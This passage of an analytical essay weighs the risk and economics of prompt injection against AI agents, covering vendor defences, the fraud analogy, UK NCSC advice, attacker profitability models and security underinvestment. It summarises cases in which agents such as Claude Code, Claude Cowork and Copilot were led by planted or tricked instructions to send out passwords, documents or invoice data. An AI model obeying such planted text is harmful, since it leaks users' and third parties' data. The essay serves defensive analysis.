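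The classifier replaces most of the approval boxes previously shown to users. Anthropic had found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. This is a problem for any vendor whose last defence is user confirmation.

Anthropic therefore puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what an agent can reach. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included reading a file of passwords and sending it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences had nothing to detect because the request came from the user. Limiting access would have prevented this, either by blocking the outgoing connection or by keeping the file out of Claude's reach.

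These limits can have gaps. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. Outside researchers planted a file that made Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. EchoLeak had used an approved Microsoft service in much the same way. Anthropic closed this gap by accepting only requests that carried the user's own session credentials. This kind of fix supports the vendors' case because it blocks that route whatever the attacker writes.

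The evidence that vendors need a public release to learn is weaker. OpenAI's attacker found the resignation email in a simulator, which does not require customers. OpenAI could in principle have done that work before launching Atlas, and it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 before release. Vendors do need real users to find out how people behave, and Anthropic could hardly have discovered the 93% approval rate without them. But vendors can learn some of this from a limited pilot, which puts far fewer people at risk.

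### How well the fraud analogy holds

The analogy describes the attacks themselves well. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. A filter would have to judge whether such claims were true, often without the necessary context.

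OpenAI concludes that companies should treat an agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to the worker, so the employer caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a similar limit called Safe Url, which looks for cases where the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, then either asks the user whether to proceed or blocks the transfer.

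The Decoder objects that the analogy shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to spot a scam, whereas injection exploits a technical flaw that only the vendor can fix. This is only partly fair to OpenAI, since the customer service example makes the system's designer responsible for the limits. But in its December post, OpenAI also advised users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", and many people want an agent for that kind of task.

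A vendor can also retrain every copy of its agent at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas, while a bank has to warn its customers one by one. But an attacker who finds wording that works can use it against every copy until the vendor responds.

The analogy is weaker once an attack has succeeded. People put up with card fraud partly because banks can see the payments, sometimes reverse them, and often refund victims.

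In these accounts of their defences, none of the four companies offers compensation for a hijack. If an agent makes a fraudulent purchase, the user's bank might refund it, but the bank could argue that the user had authorised the agent to spend. A refund is also little use to someone whose confidential files have been stolen. Mick McNeil, who runs an AI company, says that organisations that use agents may have to answer for the losses themselves, and that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

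Vendors can detect some attacks. Anthropic monitors customers' traffic to block them, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, and OpenAI looks for them across its products. But data theft is harder for a victim to notice than fraud, because a copied file is still in its place. Anthropic warns that once a planted instruction has made an agent leak data, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

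In an example from Microsoft, a finance department's agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. Someone changes the service's description, which the agent reads as instructions. The next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent attaches a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its request to the service. The analyst gets a normal-looking answer, and the default settings may not raise an alert.

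Whether harm can be reversed depends on what the agent did. A company can cancel a stolen password or restore a deleted file from a backup, and Claude Cowork can work in a folder without permission to delete anything. But a company can't make a contract confidential again after a criminal has read it. The analogy is therefore strongest for payments and weakest for data theft, which Microsoft describes as one of the most widely demonstrated results of injection.

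### The UK government's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its advice two weeks before OpenAI published its account of Atlas. In the NCSC's advice, David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this in ordinary software, but he argues that they can't fully do so in a language model. He therefore tells developers to assume an attacker could use any tool the agent has, and to limit the damage with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

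Much of David C's advice supports the vendors. He treats prompt injection as a risk to manage and does not tell organisations to stop using agents. He recommends reducing both the chance of an attack and its effects, and cites Microsoft's work on marking outside text as a way to make attacks harder. He also advises keeping detailed logs, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failures may show up in them. Logs would help less against attackers who practise on their own accounts first, as the EchoLeak researchers did.

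Other parts support the critics. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not also search the user's private files, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Following the rule strictly would make the assistant safer, but it couldn't use those files to answer the email.

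OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's connections to the web and outside services, which leaves a hijacked agent fewer ways to send data out. The setting also disables or limits some useful features. OpenAI designed it for people at higher risk, so most users keep those features and remain exposed. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some of the risks of connecting an agent to the web.

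David C's history of SQL injection partly supports the vendors' case. Attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were central to many websites but few sites had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare. Defences did improve with use, as the vendors say, but victims were harmed in the meantime, and programmers had a complete fix to adopt, which agent vendors lack. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build agents without planning for prompt injection.

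## The sceptics' case: demonstrations overstate the danger

David C's warning about a wave of breaches assumes that criminals will exploit prompt injection once enough organisations depend on agents. Sceptics think this overlooks criminals' need for attacks that are profitable. The researchers who hijacked Copilot and Devin showed that attacks are possible, but they chose their own targets and didn't have to make money from the attacks, so their work doesn't show that criminals could profit from them.

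The sceptics' argument is older than AI agents. Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley, used it in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most people with poor passwords come to no harm. They were writing about mass attacks on ordinary internet users, so anyone who applies their reasoning to prompt injection has to check that it still fits.

### Why most exploitable users go unharmed

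Florêncio and Herley noticed that far less harm occurs than we would expect if security were, as people often say, only as strong as its weakest link. In a survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, but estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had accounts hijacked each year.

Their explanation is that criminals attack in bulk and can't tell beforehand who will fall for an attack. The attack therefore has to pay on average, across everyone it reaches. In simplified form, their sum is:

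expected profit = (1 − s) × Σ(pᵢ × Gᵢ) − C

Here pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on person i, and Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person. The attacker adds these up over everyone attacked. The chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud is s, and C is the cost of the whole campaign.

One sceptical argument uses the example of someone whose dog's name is the password to a $100 bank account. Suppose that 1% of people do this, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in a million. If 100 criminals try it because it is so simple, and all reach the same accounts, each can expect about $1 for every million people attacked.

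The person with the bad password is safe because too few others have the same weakness. Florêncio and Herley call this free riding, and add that everyone can be careless "so long as they are sloppy in different ways". This is less reassuring for agents. Although people connect their agents to different accounts and grant different permissions, millions of them use copies of the same product, so wording that hijacks one copy may well hijack the rest.

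A working attack can also go unused because criminals have an easier one. Florêncio and Herley give the example of researchers who made European payment terminals accept a card without the right PIN. Criminals had little reason to use this attack, since European shops also took American cards, which lacked PIN protection. In the same way, a criminal who wants a company's email may find it easier to trick an employee into revealing a password than to hijack the employee's AI assistant.

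An attacker who gets in also has to turn that access into money. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule" to pass the money on in a form the bank can't recall. The supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. He cites an estimate that a network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million.

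An attacker who manipulates a trading agent may gain little from the trades it makes. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), researchers planted false news in the information an agent read before trading. The agent had $20,000 to trade with, and one favourable item made it place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. The paper estimates that an attacker trading ahead of those orders would make about $10 per agent. But the item cost less than a cent to write, and every agent reading the same feed would see it, so an attack on a thousand agents would bring in about $10,000.

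### The attacker's sum for an agent

For a planted web page, the calculation looks like this:

profit = visits × share of agents with useful permissions × success rate × gain per hijack − cost

A visit is an agent reading the page once. Permissions are useful if they let the agent reach something the attacker can spend or sell. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a very similar calculation for ordinary cyberattacks. They multiply the profit per exploit by the number of people affected, then subtract the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

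All the figures in this table are invented. In each case, the attacker pays $150 for a criminal tool and gains $50 from each hijack.

| Case | Visits | Useful permissions | Success rate | Yield | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few agents have useful permissions | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | $100 | −$50 |
| More agents have them | 10,000 | 10% | 2% | $1,000 | $850 |
| More agents have them, but defences improve | 10,000 | 10% | 0.2% | $100 | −$50 |
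| Few agents have them, but more visit | 20,000 | 1% | 2% | $200 | $50 |

In the first case, the attacker hijacks two agents but loses money. A sceptic would say that attackers currently lose money on prompt injection, and that this explains why far more of the reported successes come from researchers than from criminals.

The same figures also show how quickly that could change. The attacker breaks even when 1.5% of agents have useful permissions, so a rise of half a percentage point from 1% would be enough to cover the attacker's costs. Until then, the public record would show almost nothing, and nobody could tell from it how close the attack was to breaking even.

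Visits and useful permissions both tend to grow as agents spread, and personal agents such as Muse and Dots increase both. The calculation multiplies the two, so doubling both quadruples the yield. Vendors can reduce the yield by lowering the attack's success rate. If 10% of agents have useful permissions, that rate must fall below 0.3% to make the hypothetical attack unprofitable again.

The gain per hijack could rise or fall. Spending caps and approval steps reduce it. So does competition between criminals, at least when they are after money, which only one of them can take. Florêncio and Herley limited their analysis to such assets. A stolen document is different because several thieves can each copy and sell it.

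The cost of the tool matters less the longer an attacker uses it. Someone who buys it once and leaves the page up for 15,000 visits breaks even with the other figures unchanged. Attack tools may also get cheaper. But Herley observes that an attack that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals. An agent vendor that spots a malicious page can block it or retrain its model, so the attacker may not get enough visits to break even.

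The other main obstacle Herley identifies is finding the right victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The criminal must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. This is a serious problem for attacks that take effort per victim, but much less of one for a planted page, because agents come to the page by themselves and the attacker wastes almost no effort on those without useful permissions.

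### A practitioner's view

Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks, makes part of the sceptics' argument. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, an undated essay that he corrected in February 2026, he writes that 99% of companies needn't worry about "adversarial robustness", a model's ability to withstand prompt injection and jailbreaking.

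His reason is that the harm an attack can do depends on the agent's permissions. A chatbot with no tools can only say something embarrassing, and a coding agent can do little harm if it runs in a sealed environment with no outside data. He also wrote that nobody had yet seen "any really damaging instances" of either kind of attack. The 99% is a rough judgement, but it corresponds to the small share of useful permissions in the first row of the table.

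He is too reassuring about assistants that answer questions from a company's records, which he considers safe if the company has set access rights properly. In EchoLeak, Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, but the attacker's email made it pass that information on, so the attack didn't depend on a mistake in access rights.

Schulhoff doesn't think the danger is small in general, though. He says the defences companies buy don't work, and cites an email assistant that can both read and send messages as a real risk. He attributes the lack of serious harm partly to agents not being widely used and partly to their not being very good yet. As both change, he expects people to lose money and data, or be physically hurt once models control robots. Schulhoff sells security training and testing, so he has little commercial reason to play down the danger.

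### How often criminals use ordinary vulnerabilities

Sceptics can draw a base rate from research on how often attackers use known flaws in ordinary software. Most published flaws get a CVE number in a public catalogue, as EchoLeak did. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use each one, using records of real attacks from many networks. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, the first study of the system's performance, covered 237,687 CVEs and found signs of exploitation for only about 6%. Half of those never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations.

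Empirical Security (2026), the company that trains EPSS, gave a more recent and lower figure when it announced the model's fifth version in May 2026. It said that attackers ever exploit about one in 40 published vulnerabilities (2.5%). But the company's *Empirical Foundation* reports that it tracks more than 18,000 exploited CVEs, which is about 5.7% of the 318,000 that the new version scores. One in 40 is also the score that a random guess would get in the company's test of the model, so the figure may describe exploitation during the test period rather than over a flaw's whole life. About 6% is the better estimate of the share ever seen exploited.

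The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list of flaws it knows attackers have used. It had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). By 27 September 2026 it had 1,726, or about 0.5% of the CVEs that EPSS scores. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* combines CISA's list with four others, for a total of 3,136 flaws, or about 1%. The shares range from 0.5% to 6% largely because the lists differ in how much evidence they draw on and what they require to include a flaw.

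If criminals used demonstrated prompt injections at the 6% rate, they would have used about one of the 17 cases on Willison's list. There would be roughly a one-in-three chance that they had used none, if the cases were independent. So a list of demonstrations with no matching crimes wouldn't show that agents were any safer than other software.

Newly published software flaws (CVEs) have recently increased much faster than newly exploited ones. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, reports that published CVEs rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while newly exploited ones rose 10%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs was 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows another 12,087 CVEs in the first three weeks of November. Attackers often take months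 or years to use a flaw, so the ratio for this year's CVEs may still rise.

Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, of which attackers had used 14. He concluded that the tools' effect on attacks had been "real but modest". His judgement concerns the use of AI to find software flaws, not prompt injection, but it supports the sceptics' general point that more known vulnerabilities don't necessarily lead to more breaches.

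Criminals are already attacking the software around agents with more familiar methods. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products. Attackers used ordinary flaws in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to run their own code, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency miners. The Hacker News reported in November that CISA's list included six Langflow flaws. This fits Florêncio and Herley's point about easier alternatives, because these attackers already knew how to make money from a hijacked server.

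### Why prompt injection may not follow the base rate

One explanation for the low rate in ordinary software is that exploits take a lot of work to build. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that this initial work makes attackers slow to start using new flaws. Their model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use flaws that are easy to exploit, and only one in each version of a program. They found support for these predictions in records of mass attacks.

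An attacker can write a prompt injection in plain English, without any code, and the same text may work on several products, as Rehberger showed when his AgentHopper virus spread through four coding agents. If attacks take much less effort to prepare, attackers have less reason to wait, and even attacks that gain little become worth trying.

This advantage has limits. EchoLeak's instructions were ordinary prose, but getting the data out depended on gaps specific to Microsoft's product. Making an agent send an email or buy something is easier, because the agent already has the tools to do it. The base rate is therefore more relevant to attacks that need a hidden way to get data out than to those that use an agent's normal functions.

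Demonstrations also can't be counted the way CVEs are. A CVE usually describes one flaw in one product, which a patch can remove, whereas most of the demonstrations exploit the same weakness, which all current language models share and no patch removes. It makes little sense to say that criminals will exploit 6% of that weakness. They could adapt a single profitable method for many agents, even if they ignored every other demonstration.

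The records used to estimate the base rate are also incomplete, and those for prompt injection may be even less complete. Empirical Security warns that a lack of observed activity "only means we did not see it". Security tools can recognise the traffic of many known exploits, but a planted instruction may look like any other sentence in an email. Google has searched the public web for known patterns of injection, but that search can't cover private mailboxes.

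### Targeted attacks and rare, large losses

The argument about average profit doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one particular victim, as Florêncio and Herley acknowledge. They leave out spies, people seeking revenge and anyone pursuing a single target, and write that a person facing a determined individual attacker can "afford to neglect no defense". They also study consumers, not companies. Their reasoning therefore applies better to someone with a Muse account than to a law firm that uses Copilot.

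Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival would pay $200,000 for a company's takeover plans, and that an attack on the company's AI office assistant costs $5,000 to prepare and has a 10% chance of working. The expected gain is $20,000, so the attacker makes an average profit of $15,000, even if most mailboxes contain nothing worth stealing. Sceptics object that researchers choose their targets and spend as long as they like on an attack. Targeted attackers do the same, so the demonstrations are fairly realistic for this kind of crime.

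Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that such attackers need victims whose value is both visible and far above average. Few private individuals fit that description. Companies fit it more often, since their clients, products and pending deals may be public.

Language models could also let criminals find valuable information in data they have already stolen. Carlini and colleagues ran models on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company. Without human help, a model found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring an attack to one. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let attackers do both, though they said in 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely.

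Even if attacks seldom pay, a victim can lose far more than the attacker gains. The attacker in the trading test made about $10 from an agent that had committed $16,000 or more based on a false report. A company setting its security budget has to consider its own possible loss, and the attacker's profit matters only because it affects how likely an attack is.

A long period without losses is weak evidence about the risk of rare, large ones. If 20 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance every year of losing $20 million through a hijacked agent, there is about an 82% chance that none of them will have such a loss in ten years. Yet each company's expected loss is $20,000 a year, and it could reasonably spend up to that amount to remove the risk.

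Herley recommends giving priority to attacks that criminals are clearly profiting from, and accepts that defenders will sometimes find out too late. This rule is sensible for card fraud, where each loss is small and the bank can see it and change its checks. It works badly for a company whose takeover plans have leaked, because the company may have no clear evidence of the attack until it has suffered the loss.

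## The economists' case: sellers underinvest because others bear the losses

A company whose takeover plans leak through a hijacked AI assistant could lose millions, while the assistant's vendor might lose one customer. Economists expect a vendor in that position to spend too little on security because most of the benefit would go to others. Unlike NASA's managers, who misjudged the risk, the vendor's managers may understand the danger and still underspend.

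In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead companies to invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society, and that this underinvestment can be rational for each company.

### Who had to prove the fraud

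*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives the best-known example, comparing countries with different rules for disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

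Anderson concluded that a system is likely to have problems when the people able to protect it are not the ones who suffer if it fails. Evidence from a handful of countries can't prove this, since their banks may have differed in other ways. But it does suggest that a security budget is a poor measure of security, and that companies shielded from losses improve only after the losses become too large to ignore.

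A company that buys an agent from a vendor is in much the same position as the British bank customer. To claim compensation, it would have to show that the agent obeyed a planted email and not an employee. As Anthropic has warned, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. The vendor may also hold records that the buyer can't see.

Deployers can also pass losses on to others. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian, who thought people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computers but not $1 to stop criminals using those computers to attack Amazon. A company that connects an agent to its email is in a similar position, because the mailbox contains its clients' contracts and a leak could harm those clients.

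Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow because the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while checking an agent's work still takes human time. Companies therefore have a reason to skip the checks, keep the savings and leave others exposed to the risk. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that would make companies pay for rare, severe failures.

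### Buyers who can't judge security

Customers could still push vendors to improve by paying more for safer agents, but only if they can tell which agents are safer. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated this problem with used cars, whose sellers know more about them than buyers do. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars may choose not to sell.

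In Anderson's simple version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average of $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which leaves only bad cars. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

Akerlof's own model has a more extreme result, in which no cars sell at any price even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value each car at its quality, and buyers would value it at one and a half times as much. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality p or less, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average car at three-quarters of p, so they don't buy.

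A company choosing between two AI office assistants can compare their prices and features, but it can't easily compare how often attempts to hijack them would succeed. OpenAI's account of hardening Atlas and Google's account of protecting Gemini gave no success rates for attacks. If one vendor spent heavily to halve the success rate of attacks on its assistant, customers might not notice, and a rival that spent the money on new features could win the sale.

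The analogy is imperfect because used-car sellers know what is wrong with their cars, while agent vendors are often surprised by attacks on their products. The market for agents is also growing quickly, whereas Akerlof's market shrinks or disappears. A weaker version of his argument fits better. Customers buy agents for what they can do and won't pay extra for security they can't see.

Akerlof described several ways around the problem. A seller can offer a guarantee, which moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets customers retaliate against poor quality by no longer buying the brand. Licensing sets a minimum standard, as it does for doctors. Agent vendors have well-known brands, but customers can retaliate only if they find out about a breach and trace it to the agent. Large vendors may even face less pressure, since Anderson observed that managers often buy second-rate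 products from large suppliers to avoid blame.

Independent testing could help, depending on who pays for it. Anderson compared the US government's Orange Book scheme, in which the government tested products it meant to rely on, with a European scheme in which the vendor hired the tester. Vendors in the European scheme looked for the most lenient laboratory, and the later international standard, Common Criteria, still had vendors hire the tester. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and thought the system worked well in none of them. A vendor that pays for tests of its agent and chooses which results to publish has the same incentive to seek a lenient tester.

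### Rewards for being first

Anderson also explained why software companies release products early and secure them later. Software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. It often becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and customers find it expensive to switch. Markets like this tend to have one dominant firm, so entering early can be worth more than getting security right. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational in many markets.

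Strict security can also put off the outside developers whose programs make a platform worth having. Anderson used this to explain why Microsoft's Windows 95 had little security, and why programmers could easily bypass the controls in Windows NT. Agents also depend on outside developers, who build the connectors that link agents to shops, calendars and company databases. A vendor that demands tight limits on every connector may end up with fewer connectors.

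It isn't clear how strongly these rewards apply to agents. Someone who has connected an agent to their mail, calendar and payment accounts has some reason to stay with it, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all sell competing agents, and no single firm has taken the market. Vendors can also update agents on their own servers, which makes it cheaper to launch first and fix flaws later than it was for software sold on disks. That saving doesn't help a customer whose files leaked before the fix.

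### How much a vendor would spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave a way to calculate how much a firm should spend on protecting its information. If z is the spending, S(z) the chance of a breach at that level of spending, and L the loss from a breach, the firm should choose the z that minimises

z + S(z) × L

The firm should keep spending as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of S(z), Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is at most about 37% of the firm's expected loss if it spent nothing. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to the model, writes this limit as vL/e, where v is the chance of a breach with no spending and e is about 2.718.

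Gordon and Loeb's firm protects its own information and bears the whole loss. To adapt the model to an agent vendor, let the vendor bear only a share θ of the loss, with customers and third parties bearing the rest. The vendor then minimises

z + θ × S(z) × L

As an invented example, suppose that a breach would cost $100 million in total and that its probability is S(z) = 0.2/(1 + z), where z is the vendor's security spending in millions of dollars. With no spending, the chance of a breach is 20%. The first million dollars halves it to 10%, and the second lowers it to 6.7%, so each million achieves less than the one before. If the vendor bears a share θ of the loss, its best choice is z = √(20θ) − 1, or zero if that is negative.

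| Vendor's share of the loss (θ) | Vendor's spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss to others | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.47m | 4.5% | $0 | $7.9m |
| 50% | $2.16m | 6.3% | $3.2m | $8.5m |
| 10% | $0.41m | 14.1% | $12.7m | $14.6m |
| 5% | $0 | 20% | $19.0m | $20.0m |

The last column adds the vendor's spending to everyone's expected losses. When the vendor's share of the losses falls from 100% to 10%, the vendor cuts its spending by almost 90% and the chance of a breach roughly triples. The total expected cost rises from $7.9 million to $14.6 million.

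A vendor that bears 10% of the loss could spend $3.47 million anyway. That would save everyone a combined $6.6 million, but it would raise the vendor's own expected cost from $1.8 million to $3.9 million. A competitor that didn't do the same could charge less.

Most of the excess cost in the table arises when the vendor bears only a small share of the loss. A vendor that bears half the loss spends enough to keep the total within about $0.5 million of the best possible result, while one that bears 5% or less spends nothing. If real agents are even roughly like this, the law wouldn't need to make vendors pay for all losses, but raising their share from a few per cent to half would make a large difference.

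Nobody has measured θ, the vendor's share of the losses, for a real agent. It includes compensation, lost business, product repairs and regulatory fines. A public scandal could make θ large. Undetected thefts cost the vendor nothing, so they lower θ even for a vendor that would lose heavily from a known breach.

Low spending doesn't prove that a vendor is neglecting other people's losses, because more spending might reduce the risk very little. Suppose it took 20 times as much money to get the same reduction in risk. The first million dollars would then lower the chance of a breach from 20% to about 19% and prevent only $0.95 million of expected loss, so even a vendor that bore the entire loss would spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb similarly argue that a firm should not always concentrate on its most vulnerable information, because that information may cost too much to protect.

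No amount of spending can yet eliminate prompt injection, so a vendor could reasonably say that it has stopped spending because further training does little. That defence is weaker for flaws that are easy to fix, such as the forged click in Anthropic's Chrome extension, which needed one line of code to fix.

The model also assumes that the chance of a breach, S(z), is a fixed function of the vendor's spending. But criminals may move to less protected targets or work harder on a valuable one, and S(z) would then also depend on what other vendors spend and what the agent can access.

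### When competition increases safety spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents an economic model in which competition can make companies spend more on safety. A provider sells access to a language model to at least two rival firms, which use it in their products. The firms could be, for example, travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

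The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. When the model causes an accident, the firm bears the cost and the provider does not. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much imperfect training adds to it. The amount of safety data is n for the provider and k for the firm. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's task less well, and β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. Tsoy took this form from research on how models improve with more data, but it matches one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas. With β = 1, the accident term falls the same way the chance of a breach does in the worked example.

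A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Part of the firm's gain from those sales is its rivals' loss, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If enough firms sell similar products, they can even spend more than would be best for firms and consumers together. Tsoy's formula rules this out when there are only two firms.

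The provider has a weaker incentive because, although it can charge more for a safer model, each firm keeps part of the benefit. For example, suppose the provider captures half of the gains from each deal through subscription fees, ρ is 0.5, and the firms also do some training. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then buys only about a quarter as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

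Tsoy's treatment of liability challenges the worked example. If a regulator moves part of the existing cost of accidents from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match. The firms pay less for accidents and more for access, and nobody changes how much they spend on safety. Adding liability beyond what the firms already bear can increase safety spending if training prevents most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, which leaves less reason to invest.

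The vendor's share of the loss matters less when everyone who might lose can bargain over the price. A bank buying an office assistant could demand a discount to cover the risk, or insist that the vendor accept some liability. But a client whose contract is in the bank's mailbox isn't part of that negotiation. The argument that vendors underinvest is therefore strongest for losses to third parties and to customers who can't judge the risk well enough to demand a discount.

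Tsoy's optimistic results also depend on the firms being alike, AI not letting one of them drive the others out of business, and regulators enforcing their rules perfectly. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. A prompt injection that exposes one email might count as such an error, but a single piece of wording that hijacks thousands of agents at once would not. The errors in the model are accidents, whereas an attacker can change tactics in response to training. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers.

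### How a weak rule can reduce safety

If markets do provide too little security, a government could require a minimum level. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a requirement can backfire. The paper studies a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two agree on how to divide the revenue, the developer chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist then adds more.

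The effect appears in their simplest version of the game, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, because customers pay more for a safer product. Adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1.0 and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

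Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9. The developer can stop investing, because the law will force the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist adds 0.9 at a cost of 0.81 and stays in business because it still makes a profit of 0.09. The developer's profit rises to 0.9. The finished product meets the legal minimum, but its safety has fallen from 1.0 to 0.9.

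The rule backfires because it requires slightly less than the companies would have provided anyway, and because it applies only to the specialist. A minimum a little above 1.0 would have improved the product, as would keeping the 0.9 rule and requiring the developer to add at least 0.6. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable rules for both companies can even leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

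Tsoy's model doesn't have this effect because the provider spends on safety before negotiating its fees. Firms then pay less for a less safe AI model, so the provider can't profit by cutting back. In the other model, the companies divide the revenue before the provider spends on safety. Tsoy's result requires buyers to see how safe the AI model is, but Akerlof's used-car buyers can't judge quality before they buy. If deployers can't measure how easily an agent can be hijacked, its price may not fall when the developer spends less on safety, and a weak rule for deployers alone becomes more dangerous.

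Both models are theoretical, and neither shows how often real rules backfire. Tsoy also finds that very strict rules can reduce profits so much that firms refuse to use the AI model or the provider leaves the market.

### What contracts and insurance cover

For now, contracts do much to determine who bears losses, and vendors write most of those contracts. The US terms of use that OpenAI introduced for individuals in December 2024 limit its liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Under the same terms, someone who had paid $20 a month for a Dot over the past year could recover at most $240, which is less than 5% of the loss if the agent lost them $5,000. OpenAI would bear a larger share if news of the loss drove other customers away.

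These terms leave most of the risk with the buyer, which is nearly the opposite of what the guarantees Akerlof described would do. Large companies can sometimes negotiate better terms. The terms don't bind third parties, who never agreed to them, but third parties would usually have to prove that the vendor or deployer was negligent. American courts often reject negligence claims when the loss is purely financial.

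A deployer might hope that its insurer would pay and that insurance would encourage better security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers would offer more cover to companies that took preventive measures and base premiums on how well each company protected itself. For example, an insurer might charge less for an AI assistant that couldn't read outside email and search private files at the same time.

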